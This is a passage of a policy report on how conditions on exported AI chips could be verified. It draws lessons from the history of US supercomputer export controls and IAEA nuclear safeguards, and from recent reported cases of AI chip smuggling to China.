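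The plan also covered remote access, long before the November 2026 rule on rented AI chips. It prohibited "remote computational access" without US authorisation, and defined computational access as the ability to create, load or execute a program. Someone who only entered transactions into an approved program, such as a bank clerk, did not have computational access. Where remote users had full computational access, the Bureau of Industry and Security could require additional signed commitments for each user's site. An agreement on AI chips could similarly distinguish customers who run their own training programs from those who only send questions to a finished model.

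US regulations still contained a safeguard plan requirement for high-performance computers in August 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Legal text for this kind of checking therefore already exists, but that does not show how much of it officials ever put into practice.

### Israel and the site that nobody could visit

In November 1994 the United States approved the sale of nine powerful computers to Israeli universities. The most controversial were two supercomputers, one from Cray and one from IBM. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, the Cray, rated at 5,225 MTOPS, would serve a network connecting several universities, some of which had links to Israel's nuclear and missile programmes. The Wisconsin Project, a Washington research group, opposed looser controls, so its judgements are partisan, but it describes the dispute among US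 agencies in detail.

Cray said that its staff would always have access to the computer and that technical committees would oversee Israel's promise not to misuse it. The company admitted that it would not watch the machine constantly and could not disable it after a diversion. If someone ran a suspiciously large calculation, Cray expected the US government to find out and ask Israel for a copy of it.

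The Department of Energy first voted against the Cray. When the dispute went to a more senior committee, the department voted for the Cray but against the smaller machines, because a weapons designer would be less likely to be detected on a university's own computer than on a shared one. Another US official argued instead that sharing made safeguards impossible, because so many people could log on. He also pointed out that Israel would be allowed to design aircraft on the Cray, and that even an expert could hardly tell the airflow calculations for an aircraft from those for a missile. Both arguments apply to shared AI data centres. Other customers or the operator may notice unusual activity, but an inspector has many more users to check, and some permitted work will look like forbidden work.

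The second case concerned a Cray supercomputer, rated at 2,625 MTOPS, for a secret site of the Israeli Ministry of Defense. In October 1995 experts from five US agencies voted against the licence because US staff could not enter the site to verify what the computer was used for. The sale became possible a few months later because the United States had stopped requiring a security plan for machines below 7,000 MTOPS, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

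The threshold had changed, but the site was still closed, the computer was the same, and Israel had offered no new assurance. A three-party agreement would have the same weakness if the supplier could change the threshold on its own, because it could then exempt a whole group of chips from inspection before the agency had resolved its doubts about them.

### Visits after shipment

The threshold change was part of a wider relaxation in January 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of BIS, sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Companies could now sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries without a licence, but needed a licence to sell military buyers anything above 2,000 MTOPS. The exporter had to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military.

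Checking the conditions on exported supercomputers was often difficult. In February 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy announced that Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory, had obtained US computers from Silicon Graphics. The company said Russian officials had told it the machines were for environmental science. Johnston notes that the laboratory's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives. The US government apparently learned of the sale from the minister's announcement, not from its own checks.

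Congress responded with a provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials had ten days to object. After delivery, the department had to carry out a post-shipment verification of every such machine, normally by visiting the site.

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) assessed these visits in *Export Controls* (1998). Over three calendar years, US embassy officials had checked 20 digital computers worldwide, and special teams from Washington had made another 19 visits in 1997. A visit could confirm that a computer was where the exporter said it would be, which gave some protection against physical diversion, but it could not establish what the computer was used for. Officials from the US weapons laboratories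 told GAO that use was easy to conceal and that the visiting officials had no specific training in computers.

Specialists could have learned more by examining the data inside the machine, but that would have been expensive and intrusive. Commerce Department officials said they might have reviewed usage logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring, and they regarded supervision of the safeguard plans as ultimately the exporter's job. Because officials were mostly not using the methods that might have worked, the failure to verify use in the 1990s is weaker evidence against verification than it would otherwise be.

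Some close allies also refused US visits. Britain, Germany and France carried out the checks themselves and sent the results to the United States, an early example of inspection by the recipient state. US officials probably accepted this because they trusted these governments not to hide a diversion.

### China

The United States had been asking China to allow post-shipment visits since the early 1980s, and China had refused on grounds of sovereignty. Refusing had few consequences for China, because US exports continued. The United States sometimes used computer sales as leverage. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Constraints on Trade With China* (Fitzwater, 1991) announced in June 1991 that it was restricting them because Chinese organisations had transferred missile technology to other countries. But the 1996 relaxation of US export controls allowed many more machines into China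 before the two governments had agreed on visits.

In June 1998 China accepted visits in principle. The U.S. House Select Committee read the agreement, whose text was secret, and described these limits:

- China treated US requests for a visit as non-binding;
- a Chinese ministry would do the checking, and US officials could attend only if invited;
- China would decide whether and when a check took place;
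- no check could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

The committee called these terms "wholly inadequate". A Commerce Department official described the arrangement more favourably, saying that the Chinese ministry did its checks with the US commercial attaché present. Even if he was right, the six-month limit would have been a serious weakness, because a buyer could move the machine or change its use after the period ended.

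The committee counted 603 US high-performance computers that China may have received. This total combines 146 unlicensed exports in 1996 and 1997, 434 planned for the first nine months of 1998, and 23 licences approved since 1994, so fewer may have arrived. By 12 November 1998, US officials had reported one completed visit and one pending.

The agreement applied only to exports after 25 June 1998, so the ratio of visits to machines makes it look slightly worse than it was. But it also excluded computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS that went to civilian buyers without a licence, and those were the great majority. Congress had required the Commerce Department to visit every machine, but China had agreed only that a few might be visited, and the department had no power to make China allow the rest.

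The best-known diversion was discovered without a visit. A Hong Kong reseller for Sun Microsystems sold a computer, supposedly for education and research, that ended up in Changsha in March 1997. A US enforcement official asked the embassy in Beijing about the buyer, and China's trade ministry eventually said that the real purchaser was a company with military ties and that the end-use statements were fictitious. Sun got the computer back in November. The trade ministry had refused to help with the return, so the recovery depended on the official's investigation of the buyer and Sun's desire to protect its position.

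The visits did not improve much over the next few years. In January 2002 a senior Commerce Department official testified that about 700 inspections were backlogged, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Some were for computers no longer advanced enough to be controlled, while Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced machines with possible military uses. The two governments reached a new understanding on end-use visits in 2004. Fewer visits, chosen by the inspecting side, would probably have been more useful than a requirement to visit every computer.

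### Why the United States relaxed the controls

The speed thresholds rose again and again, and each increase released machines from licensing or safeguards.

| Date | Threshold in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | US-Japan definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Revised definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Unlicensed sales to civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 12,300 | Unlicensed sales to civilian buyers in tier 3 |
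| January 2001 | 85,000 | Unlicensed sales to tier 3 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Unlicensed sales to tier 3 |

The rows do not all describe the same rule, but the figures rise from 195 to 190,000 in under eleven years. That is almost a thousandfold increase, or a doubling about every thirteen months.

Ordinary computers soon reached speeds that had once defined supercomputers. By 1999, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, US companies were planning to sell single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS. In 1995, a complete machine of that speed had counted as a high-performance computer. By 2004, most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the supercomputer threshold of 1991. No government could have inspected every office with a machine above that threshold. In *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, Clinton (1999) gave the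 rate of technological change as the reason for that year's reforms.

Parallel processing, in which many processors work on parts of one problem at the same time, made the thresholds easier to avoid. A buyer could import several machines below the limit and link them, or add processor boards to one machine later without telling the manufacturer. But a US defence research institute estimated that a user might need six months to a year of effort, and machines totalling 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS, to approximate a single 20,000 MTOPS computer on a limited set of problems. US agencies gave GAO no evidence that any country of concern had secretly upgraded an exported machine, but hardly anyone was inspecting the inside of the machines.

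Manufacturers also lobbied hard against the controls, and computer firms had supported Clinton's 1992 campaign. An industry-friendly group, the Council on Competitiveness, claimed that the controls remaining after 1993 cost US companies $640 million in sales and more than 12,000 jobs. In July 1995 the State Department proposed ending the arrangement with Japan unless Japan accepted higher thresholds, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995). The larger supplier was thus pressing the smaller one to relax its controls, even though coordination between suppliers can prevent a race to sell.

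The Bureau of Export Administration justified its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) by forecasting that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available within two years. It relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which argued that a machine became uncontrollable after about two years of open sale. GAO found that the study had no empirical analysis to support this conclusion. In 1998 tier 3 countries still could not readily get unrestricted machines above 2,000 MTOPS from non-US suppliers. The forecast about technology was broadly correct, but the government acted on it before foreign competition had made the controls useless.

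In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a new measure and removed the special section on high-performance computers from its regulations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

### Do the same reasons apply to AI chips?

Rapid technical progress is making fixed thresholds for AI chips outdated too, since it takes far fewer GB300s than H100s to reach the limit of 12,000,000 TPP. The limits also cover some consumer goods. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, exceeded a limit that BIS set in 2023.

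How much obsolescence weakens a condition depends on the condition's aim. Once an ordinary desktop could run a particular weapons calculation, controlling faster machines could no longer prevent that calculation. The same will probably happen to conditions meant to prevent one specific dangerous AI capability, because better chips and better training methods both make a given capability easier to reach. A condition meant to keep a recipient behind the frontier can still work if its threshold rises with the frontier, since matching the leading AI models takes ever more compute and an old chip becomes less useful for that purpose each year.

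Parallel processing should be less of a surprise this time, because AI training already uses thousands of chips at once and the November 2026 rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres. The remaining difficulty is finding all the chips that belong together, especially if a buyer spreads them over several companies or sites.

Commercial pressure applies fully to AI chips. The United States dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without enforcing it and began to consider sales of the H200 to China, although the Bureau of Industry and Security has sometimes tightened controls, as it did for China in October 2023. Cray had accepted safeguards but lost the Bangalore sale because US agencies spent two years disagreeing about them. This suggests that exporters would have less reason to campaign against checks if an agreement settled them in advance.

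The Stanford study listed six factors that affect whether a government can control a computer: its power, its size, how easily the owner can upgrade it, how many units are on the market, whether resellers handle it, and the price of the cheapest version. It suggested that tracking becomes difficult between 200 and several thousand units. A single AI chip is much harder to control than a Cray was on most of these counts. It is small, makers sell it in very large numbers, and it often passes through resellers.

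A large AI data centre is more like the Cray in New Delhi than the hundreds of separate machines across China. At 72 chips to a rack, 35,000 GB300s fill about 490 racks, which need a specialised building and a lot of power, and only a limited number of such sites exist. Permanent staff, access controls and regular audits would be affordable there, though they never were for the machines in China. Chips that go to small buyers would need another method of verification.

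## How does an international agency check the conditions on nuclear exports?

The United States sold supercomputers without involving an international agency, but from the early 1960s it had the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear exports. The United States supplied a reactor or its fuel, the buyer's government promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, and IAEA inspectors checked whether the government kept that promise. These arrangements are the best existing model for a three-party agreement on AI chips, and governments have had sixty years to find their weaknesses.

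Article III of the IAEA's Statute, the treaty that created the agency in 1957, lets two or more states that have made a nuclear deal ask the agency to apply safeguards to it. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection the agency uses to check that nobody is misusing nuclear items. The agency need not have supplied anything itself, but it cannot apply safeguards to the deal unless the parties ask. If an AI agency had a similar standing power, a supplier and a recipient could call on it without first negotiating a new treaty.

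### The agreement between the United States, Japan and the IAEA

Under a 1958 agreement with Japan, the United States had the right to check its nuclear exports there itself. In September 1963 the two governments and the agency signed a second agreement that passed most of this work to the agency, which kept an inventory of items ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan*, 1963). While an item was on the inventory, the agency applied safeguards to it and the United States suspended its own right to do so.

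After a shipment reached Japan, the two governments jointly notified the agency, normally within two weeks. The notice gave the type and quantity of the goods, the dates of shipment and receipt, and the recipient. The agency then had 30 days to object if it could not apply safeguards to them. If it did not object, it added the goods to the list, which it sent to both governments every three months. Since both governments had signed the notice, neither could easily dispute what had arrived.

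The United States took on duties too. If Japan used US equipment to produce plutonium and sent that plutonium to the United States, the US government could not use it for any military purpose. Agency inspectors could check this in the United States, although the US government could show them an equal amount of equivalent material instead.

The agency could not pass on what it learned in Japan, even to the United States, without Japan's consent. Disputes went to arbitrators. Decisions by the agency's Board of Governors, which represents its member states, could take effect in the meantime, so a party could not delay a finding against it by prolonging a dispute.

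The three parties replaced this agreement in July 1968. The new one, *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan*, set out more clearly what would happen if the agency failed. If the Board decided the agency could no longer ensure that an item was in peaceful use, the item automatically came off the list and the United States regained the right to apply its own safeguards. The agency could also give the United States its information about the item, so that US officials would not have to start from nothing. A supplier of AI chips might be more willing to hand over the checking if it could take it back in a similar way.

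However, the safeguards agreement could last only as long as the cooperation agreement between the United States and Japan, and any party could leave on six months' notice. Both agreements ended on 17 July 1988, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1991). This did little harm in Japan, which had by then accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, but the same kind of clause caused more trouble in India.

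### How the agency checks a supplied item

The agency wrote standard procedures for such agreements in the 1960s. The 1968 version, INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, appears in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The procedures bind a state only if it signs an agreement that incorporates them.

#### What comes under safeguards

The procedures apply to nuclear material that one state supplied to another under the agreement, and to material produced, processed or used in a safeguarded facility or produced from other safeguarded material. For example, if a supplier exports a reactor and the recipient fuels it with its own uranium, the fuel is under safeguards while it is in the reactor. The plutonium that forms in the fuel is also under safeguards, even after the recipient has separated it and taken it elsewhere.

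Without this rule, a recipient could keep the reactor in its permitted place and use the plutonium it produces in a bomb. An AI chip's equivalent product is a trained model, which may matter more than the chip once training is over. Inspectors can find out that plutonium is missing by weighing what remains, but they have no similar check for a copied model because copying leaves the original in place.

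A state can ask the agency to exempt small quantities of material, such as up to one kilogram of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or ten tonnes of natural uranium. These limits apply to the whole country, so a recipient cannot exempt more by dividing the material among several institutes.

#### Design review, records and reports

The agency reviews a facility's design before safeguards begin, solely to make sure that inspectors can do their work there. It may request only the minimum information it needs. The state must also submit any significant modification for review before making it. An AI agency would have similar reasons to see a data centre's plans early, since it is easier to choose where to put cameras and network monitors before the building is full of servers.

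The state and the agency then agree on a system of records. Accounting records show how much material is present, and operating records show how the operator has used the facility. The state must keep both for at least two years. It sends the agency routine reports based on these records, two to twelve times a year for a reactor. As far as possible, the reports include the state's plans for the next period. If material is lost or an accident damages the facility, the state must report this without delay.

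#### Inspections

Inspectors compare the reports with the records, measure and sample the material, and check the facility's instruments and operations. They may not run the facility or tell its staff what to do. The agency must keep inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards.

The maximum number of routine inspections depends on "effective kilograms", a measure that gives more weight to material that is closer to being usable in a bomb. For plutonium, it is simply the mass in kilograms. For uranium enriched to at least 1%, the formula is:

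effective kilograms = mass in kilograms × enrichment²

A reactor that holds 20,000 kg of uranium enriched to 3% therefore has 20,000 × 0.03², or 18 effective kilograms. Plutonium weighing just 18 kg would count the same. The limits for a reactor are as follows:

| Effective kilograms | Most routine inspections a year |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | None |
| Above 1, to a maximum of 5 | 1 |
| Above 5, to a maximum of 60 | 2 to 12, one more for each further 5 effective kilograms |
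| Above 60 | No limit: inspectors have access at all times |

The agency decides how often it may inspect a reactor from the largest of three figures: the material in the reactor, the amount that passes through in a year, and the most plutonium or other weapon-usable material the reactor could produce in a year. If only its fuel counted, the example reactor would get at most four routine inspections a year. If it could produce 70 kg of plutonium a year, inspectors could come at any time.

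AI chips have no equivalent measure yet. A thousand chips have the same total TPP whether they are in one tightly connected cluster or spread across separate offices, although the cluster is far more useful for training a large model. An agency could give connected chips more weight when it decides how often to inspect.

The agency can also make special inspections, beyond the routine maximum, if a report suggests one is desirable or if something unforeseen requires immediate action. Without them, a state with only one routine inspection a year would have little to fear for months after the inspectors left.

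#### When safeguards end

Safeguards on nuclear material can end when the recipient returns it to the supplier, or when the agency decides that it has been consumed or is no longer usable. They can also end when the recipient sends the material to another country under acceptable safeguards, or puts an equal amount of equivalent material under safeguards in its place. Safeguards on chips could end on the same grounds, although an agency would need proof that chips had been destroyed and the serial numbers of any substitutes.

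Safeguards can also end because the agreement expires. This is a serious weakness, since the reactor and its plutonium may remain usable long afterwards. Chips become outdated faster, but a five-year agreement could still expire while a large cluster was useful.

### What the supplier keeps

A supplier can leave most of the checking to the agency and still control later decisions. In the United States, the main conditions come from section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress tightened in 1978 after India's nuclear test. A recipient without nuclear weapons must generally accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, including material it did not buy from the United States. The later US-Japan cooperation agreement, in a text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, applies this condition to Japan. For the United States, which has nuclear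 weapons, the condition covers only civil activities.

The recipient also needs US consent before it sends supplied items to a third country or reprocesses fuel to separate plutonium. Under the 1963 agreement with Japan, both governments had to authorise a transfer to another country, and the agency's safeguards, or ones generally consistent with them, had to apply there. So the supplier could refuse a transfer for political reasons even if the destination had good safeguards. Resale of AI chips could work the same way, with the supplier deciding who may buy them and the agency updating its list.

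The United States can demand its exports back if the recipient tests a nuclear explosive or ends its safeguards agreement with the agency. Getting them back is hard because used reactor fuel is dangerously radioactive, and a government that has just broken an agreement may refuse to hand anything over. Chips are much easier to ship, but returning them would not undo the training already done on them.

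The United States may also arrange its own checks if the agency's checks fail. This right is most useful if the agency lacks money or staff, because the recipient may still be willing to cooperate. It is much less useful after a political break, since a government that has expelled international inspectors is unlikely to admit American ones.

### CIRUS: a promise without inspections

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised both countries that it would use their supplies only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not yet exist, and the agreements did not provide for it to inspect the reactor later.

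In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS. Canada considered this a breach of the promise and stopped nuclear cooperation. India replied that the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which governments then still discussed using to dig canals or extract gas. There was no agreed definition of "peaceful" to settle the argument, and Canada could not get the plutonium back.

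Inspections under the 1968 procedures would probably have made the diversion much harder to hide. CIRUS could produce roughly 10 kg of plutonium a year, and for a reactor of that output the procedures would have allowed only two or three routine inspections a year. But India had to separate the plutonium at a reprocessing plant, and the agency can inspect such a plant at any time if it handles more than 5 effective kilograms of safeguarded material a year. A bomb of that period needed several kilograms of plutonium, so inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing the loss.

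Even then, they could not have settled the argument about peaceful explosions, because the 1968 procedures are meant to prevent use for a "military purpose". The IAEA's later standard agreement refers instead to nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", which rules out India's interpretation. Conditions on AI chips need the same precision. If a recipient promised only that it would not use its chips for military purposes, it could argue that a model trained to find weaknesses in computer networks was for civilian security.

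### Tarapur: inspections without fuel

India's nuclear power station at Tarapur had much better safeguards. According to the IAEA, it had two US-built reactors with a combined output of 400 megawatts, and the United States supplied their first load of enriched uranium. The safeguards agreement between India, the United States and the agency took effect on 27 January 1971 (IAEA, *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of India*).

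The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply Tarapur's fuel for thirty years. After the 1974 test, Congress wanted India to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, and the 1978 law made this a condition of further exports. India refused, arguing that the United States could not add a condition to an existing contract. President Carter approved two more shipments in 1980, against the advice of the US nuclear regulator, but the dispute continued. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

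The plutonium for the test had not come from Tarapur, so by withholding fuel the United States put pressure on the part of India's programme that was already under inspection. Some Indian officials argued that India would no longer have to accept the safeguards if the United States stopped supplying fuel. India did not act on this argument, and French supply helped to keep the arrangement in place. The dispute still shows how a supplier of AI chips that stops deliveries over one facility may lose access to another.

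The agreement on Tarapur also ended too early. It expired with the cooperation agreement on 24 October 1993, according to the IAEA, although India had written that August that it intended to run the station for many more years. Inspections continued because India chose to accept a new safeguards agreement with the agency in 1994, since the original agreement no longer required them.

Reprocessing took even longer to settle. India and the United States were still negotiating over spent fuel at Tarapur almost three decades after France had replaced the United States as supplier. *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010) reports that this US-origin fuel had been accumulating there for nearly forty years. The 2010 arrangement allowed India to reprocess it only in two new national facilities under agency safeguards, neither of which India had yet built.

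### Why checking only supplied items was too narrow

Even if inspectors checked every imported fuel rod, the safeguards on Tarapur could give no assurance about the rest of India's nuclear programme. In the 1980s India started up Dhruva, a larger research reactor of its own, without safeguards. India could also run its power stations on imported fuel and save its scarce domestic uranium for unsafeguarded reactors.

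A recipient of AI chips could do the same by running its permitted commercial work on US chips and its forbidden military work on chips from another supplier. The US chips would pass every inspection, but having them would free the other chips for military use. This matters less when the supplier provides a larger share of the recipient's compute. If nearly all the advanced chips in a country come from one supplier, a list of the chips it supplied covers nearly all the chips that could be used this way.

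Item-by-item safeguards also have advantages. The recipient gives up less control over the rest of its programme, the supplier can point to a specific benefit it provided, and the inspectors know what they should find. For a country that will not accept inspections everywhere, the practical alternative may be no inspections at all. NTI's *Treaty Verification* explains that states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), including India, still use these safeguards. India's agreement on civilian facilities follows the same approach and took effect on 11 May 2009, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009). The agency's paper on the draft, published by Rediff, confirms that negotiators used the guidance for INFCIRC/66-type agreements.

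#### Comprehensive safeguards

The NPT, which took effect in 1970, changed the arrangement for most countries. Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all material in their peaceful nuclear activities, and the agency keeps a single list of that material "irrespective of its origin". The standard text for these comprehensive safeguards agreements, INFCIRC/153, is also in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*.

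Each state runs a national accounting system, and the agency checks it with its own measurements. The state divides its facilities into areas in which staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. For each area, the basic calculation is:

book inventory = last physical inventory + additions − removals

material unaccounted for = book inventory − new physical inventory

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg, leaving a book inventory of 530 kg. If inspectors find 527 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for, and the agency must judge whether measurement error could explain the difference. If a data centre starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and ships 500, inspectors should find exactly 11,500. Because chips are counted individually, a missing one might be due to a clerical error but not to measurement error.

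The text also limits how much time the agency can spend on inspections. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the maximum is 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is the amount of nuclear material in effective kilograms, though the cap is never below 450. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could receive up to 600 person-days, and one with four times as much material could receive up to 1,200, only twice as many. A similar formula would probably be reasonable for chips, because much of the work at a data centre, such as checking its cameras and records, does not grow in proportion to the number of racks.

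#### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material, but inspectors spent their time on the material states had declared. Routine inspections took place only at agreed points in declared facilities. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it first had to consult the state and get its agreement, unless the Board decided the matter was urgent.

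Iraq accepted inspections at its declared facilities while it ran a secret weapons programme at others, which the agency began to uncover after the Gulf War of 1991. In North Korea, inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium production, but the country refused the agency's 1993 request for a special inspection of two sites. According to NTI, these cases and South Africa's disclosure of its former weapons programme convinced the agency that it needed better ways to look for undeclared activities.

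The result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. States that accept it must report on uranium mining, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of important equipment. The agency also gets "complementary access", a right to visit locations outside the declared facilities.

Goodman and Stern's *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* describes a list of 15 manufacturing activities that states must declare, including the production of centrifuge rotor tubes, which a country needs to enrich uranium. An agency that knows who makes these tubes can ask where the tubes went, even if no record shows any uranium. For AI, the equivalent information might include server assembly, large cooling systems and new high-capacity power connections, because a secret data centre would need all three.

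By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, but only 144 of them also had the stronger Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The other 47 had not brought the protocol into force almost thirty years after the agency adopted it. Some of them have very little nuclear activity, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, an AI agreement that started with weak inspection rights might also be hard to strengthen later.

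#### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia is a current example of a state that has needed stricter safeguards because of its nuclear plans. For years it had a "small quantities protocol", which exempts states with little or no nuclear material from most safeguards procedures. Its version was the original one, which suspends even the state's duty to submit an initial report on its nuclear material and the agency's right to verify. The IAEA reports that the protocol stopped applying to Saudi Arabia at some point between July 2024 and June 2025. The country now has to follow the normal comprehensive procedures, but it had no Additional Protocol in force at the end of June 2025.

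The United States and Saudi Arabia announced in November 2025 that they had completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation, but they did not give the safeguards terms. US law requires comprehensive safeguards for such an agreement but does not strictly require an Additional Protocol. The United States did obtain one from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in their 2009 agreement, along with a promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on UAE territory. If Saudi Arabia gets easier terms, the UAE will have reason to ask for the same, and other buyers will have less reason to accept strict ones.

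### Matching the exporter's report with the importer's

The exporting and importing governments both report a shipment to the agency, so it does not have to rely on one government's account. Under a comprehensive agreement, the exporting state must notify the agency of any transfer above one effective kilogram at least two weeks before it prepares the material for shipping. The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), a template for the detailed rules between the agency and a state, requires the importing state's notice to arrive at least seven days before anyone unpacks the material.

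Inspectors can measure the material and seal the container before it leaves, then check the material again when the recipient opens the container. The two states must also agree on the point at which responsibility passes from one to the other, so that neither can blame the other for a loss on the way. Twice a year, the agency sends each state a list of transfers that the agency could not match with a report from the other state.

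This method would suit chips well, because the exporter could report serial numbers as well as totals, and the importer could scan the same numbers on arrival. If 2,000 chips left Taiwan for Malaysia and Malaysia reported receiving 1,900, the agency would know which 100 to ask about.

The agency can match reports of a shipment only if both the supplier and the recipient file them. The NPT's safeguards duties apply to states without nuclear weapons, so at first the agency had no regular reports from some of the biggest exporters. In 1974 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union promised to report their exports of nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons. France followed in 1984 and China in 1991, according to Goodman and Stern. An agreement on AI chips would have the same gap if it required reports only from recipients, because the supplier has the best record of what left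 the factory.

Nuclear material was also too narrow a category. The investigation in Iraq revealed that the country's secret programme had relied heavily on imported equipment, including machines with ordinary industrial uses. In 1992 the agency's staff proposed that all states should report exports of nuclear equipment, but in 1993 the Board approved only a voluntary scheme. For 2022, the agency reported that 35 states and the European Union had committed to take part but that few had submitted reports. By then, mandatory reporting under the Additional Protocol had largely replaced the scheme, so the low number of reports is only partly due to a failure of voluntary reporting.

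Under the Additional Protocol, states report exports of listed equipment every three months, giving the quantity, date and intended location in the receiving country. Importing states confirm a delivery when the agency asks. If a state reports selling reactor components and the buyer has no record of them, the agency can ask the buyer to explain and, if necessary, request access to the location. Goodman and Stern add that an exporter's report can reveal activity in a country that has no Additional Protocol and would not have reported the purchase itself. The agency also compares the reports with public trade data, which may show exports that a government failed to declare.

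Smuggling is harder to detect by comparing the two governments' records. If a reseller ships goods under a false description and the buyer hides them, neither government may have anything to report, and their records will match even though both are incomplete. The same could happen if the two governments agreed to conceal a transfer. The method is therefore best at finding omissions by one side. To find goods missing from both records, an agency would need other evidence, such as customs data or information from manufacturers.

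The list of equipment must also stay up to date. Goodman and Stern report that the Additional Protocol still uses a list based on the nuclear suppliers' list from April 1994. The suppliers have since amended their own list 13 times, but no state has formally proposed a change to the Protocol's. The Board could amend it without every state having to ratify the change, which would take effect after four months. A thirty-year delay would make a list of chips useless, so an agreement on chips should require the agency to review its list on a fixed schedule, probably at least once a year.

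## Can an inspector confirm that exported chips are where they should be?

### How smugglers have moved chips

Matching an exporter's records with an importer's is a weak defence against smuggling, and smugglers have already moved AI chips on a large scale. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 China had received smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about a third of its AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

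The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is discovered. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in banned chips inside China by their likely sales. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, but the estimates are not fully independent, since some of the same chips probably appear in both.

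SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the amount of banned NVIDIA hardware higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, but has not explained its method. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* calculates that 1.5 gigawatts could mean 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s.

Smugglers have reportedly used fake servers and copied serial numbers to try to deceive inspectors. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. They allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, far more than it had room to store or use, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China in the spring of 2025. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the accused allegedly prepared for an inspection by setting out non-working replicas with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed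 as an assistant from the site's law firm. None of this has yet been proven in court. In written testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen cited press reports that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China on to other machines.

The second case is still in dispute. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. NVIDIA catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that his company had "counted every one" of its GPUs there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The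 United States nevertheless put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist on 24 November 2026, according to The Straits Times's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026).

Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of using shell companies and forged documents to export 130 servers containing NVIDIA's B300 chips. The documents listed Japan as the destination, but Tom's Hardware reports that 74 of the servers reached China. An inspector in Japan could have detected this only by knowing that the servers were due and asking why they had not arrived.

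### Malaysia's planned disclosures

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to export US-made ones, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has acknowledged that some companies rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad.

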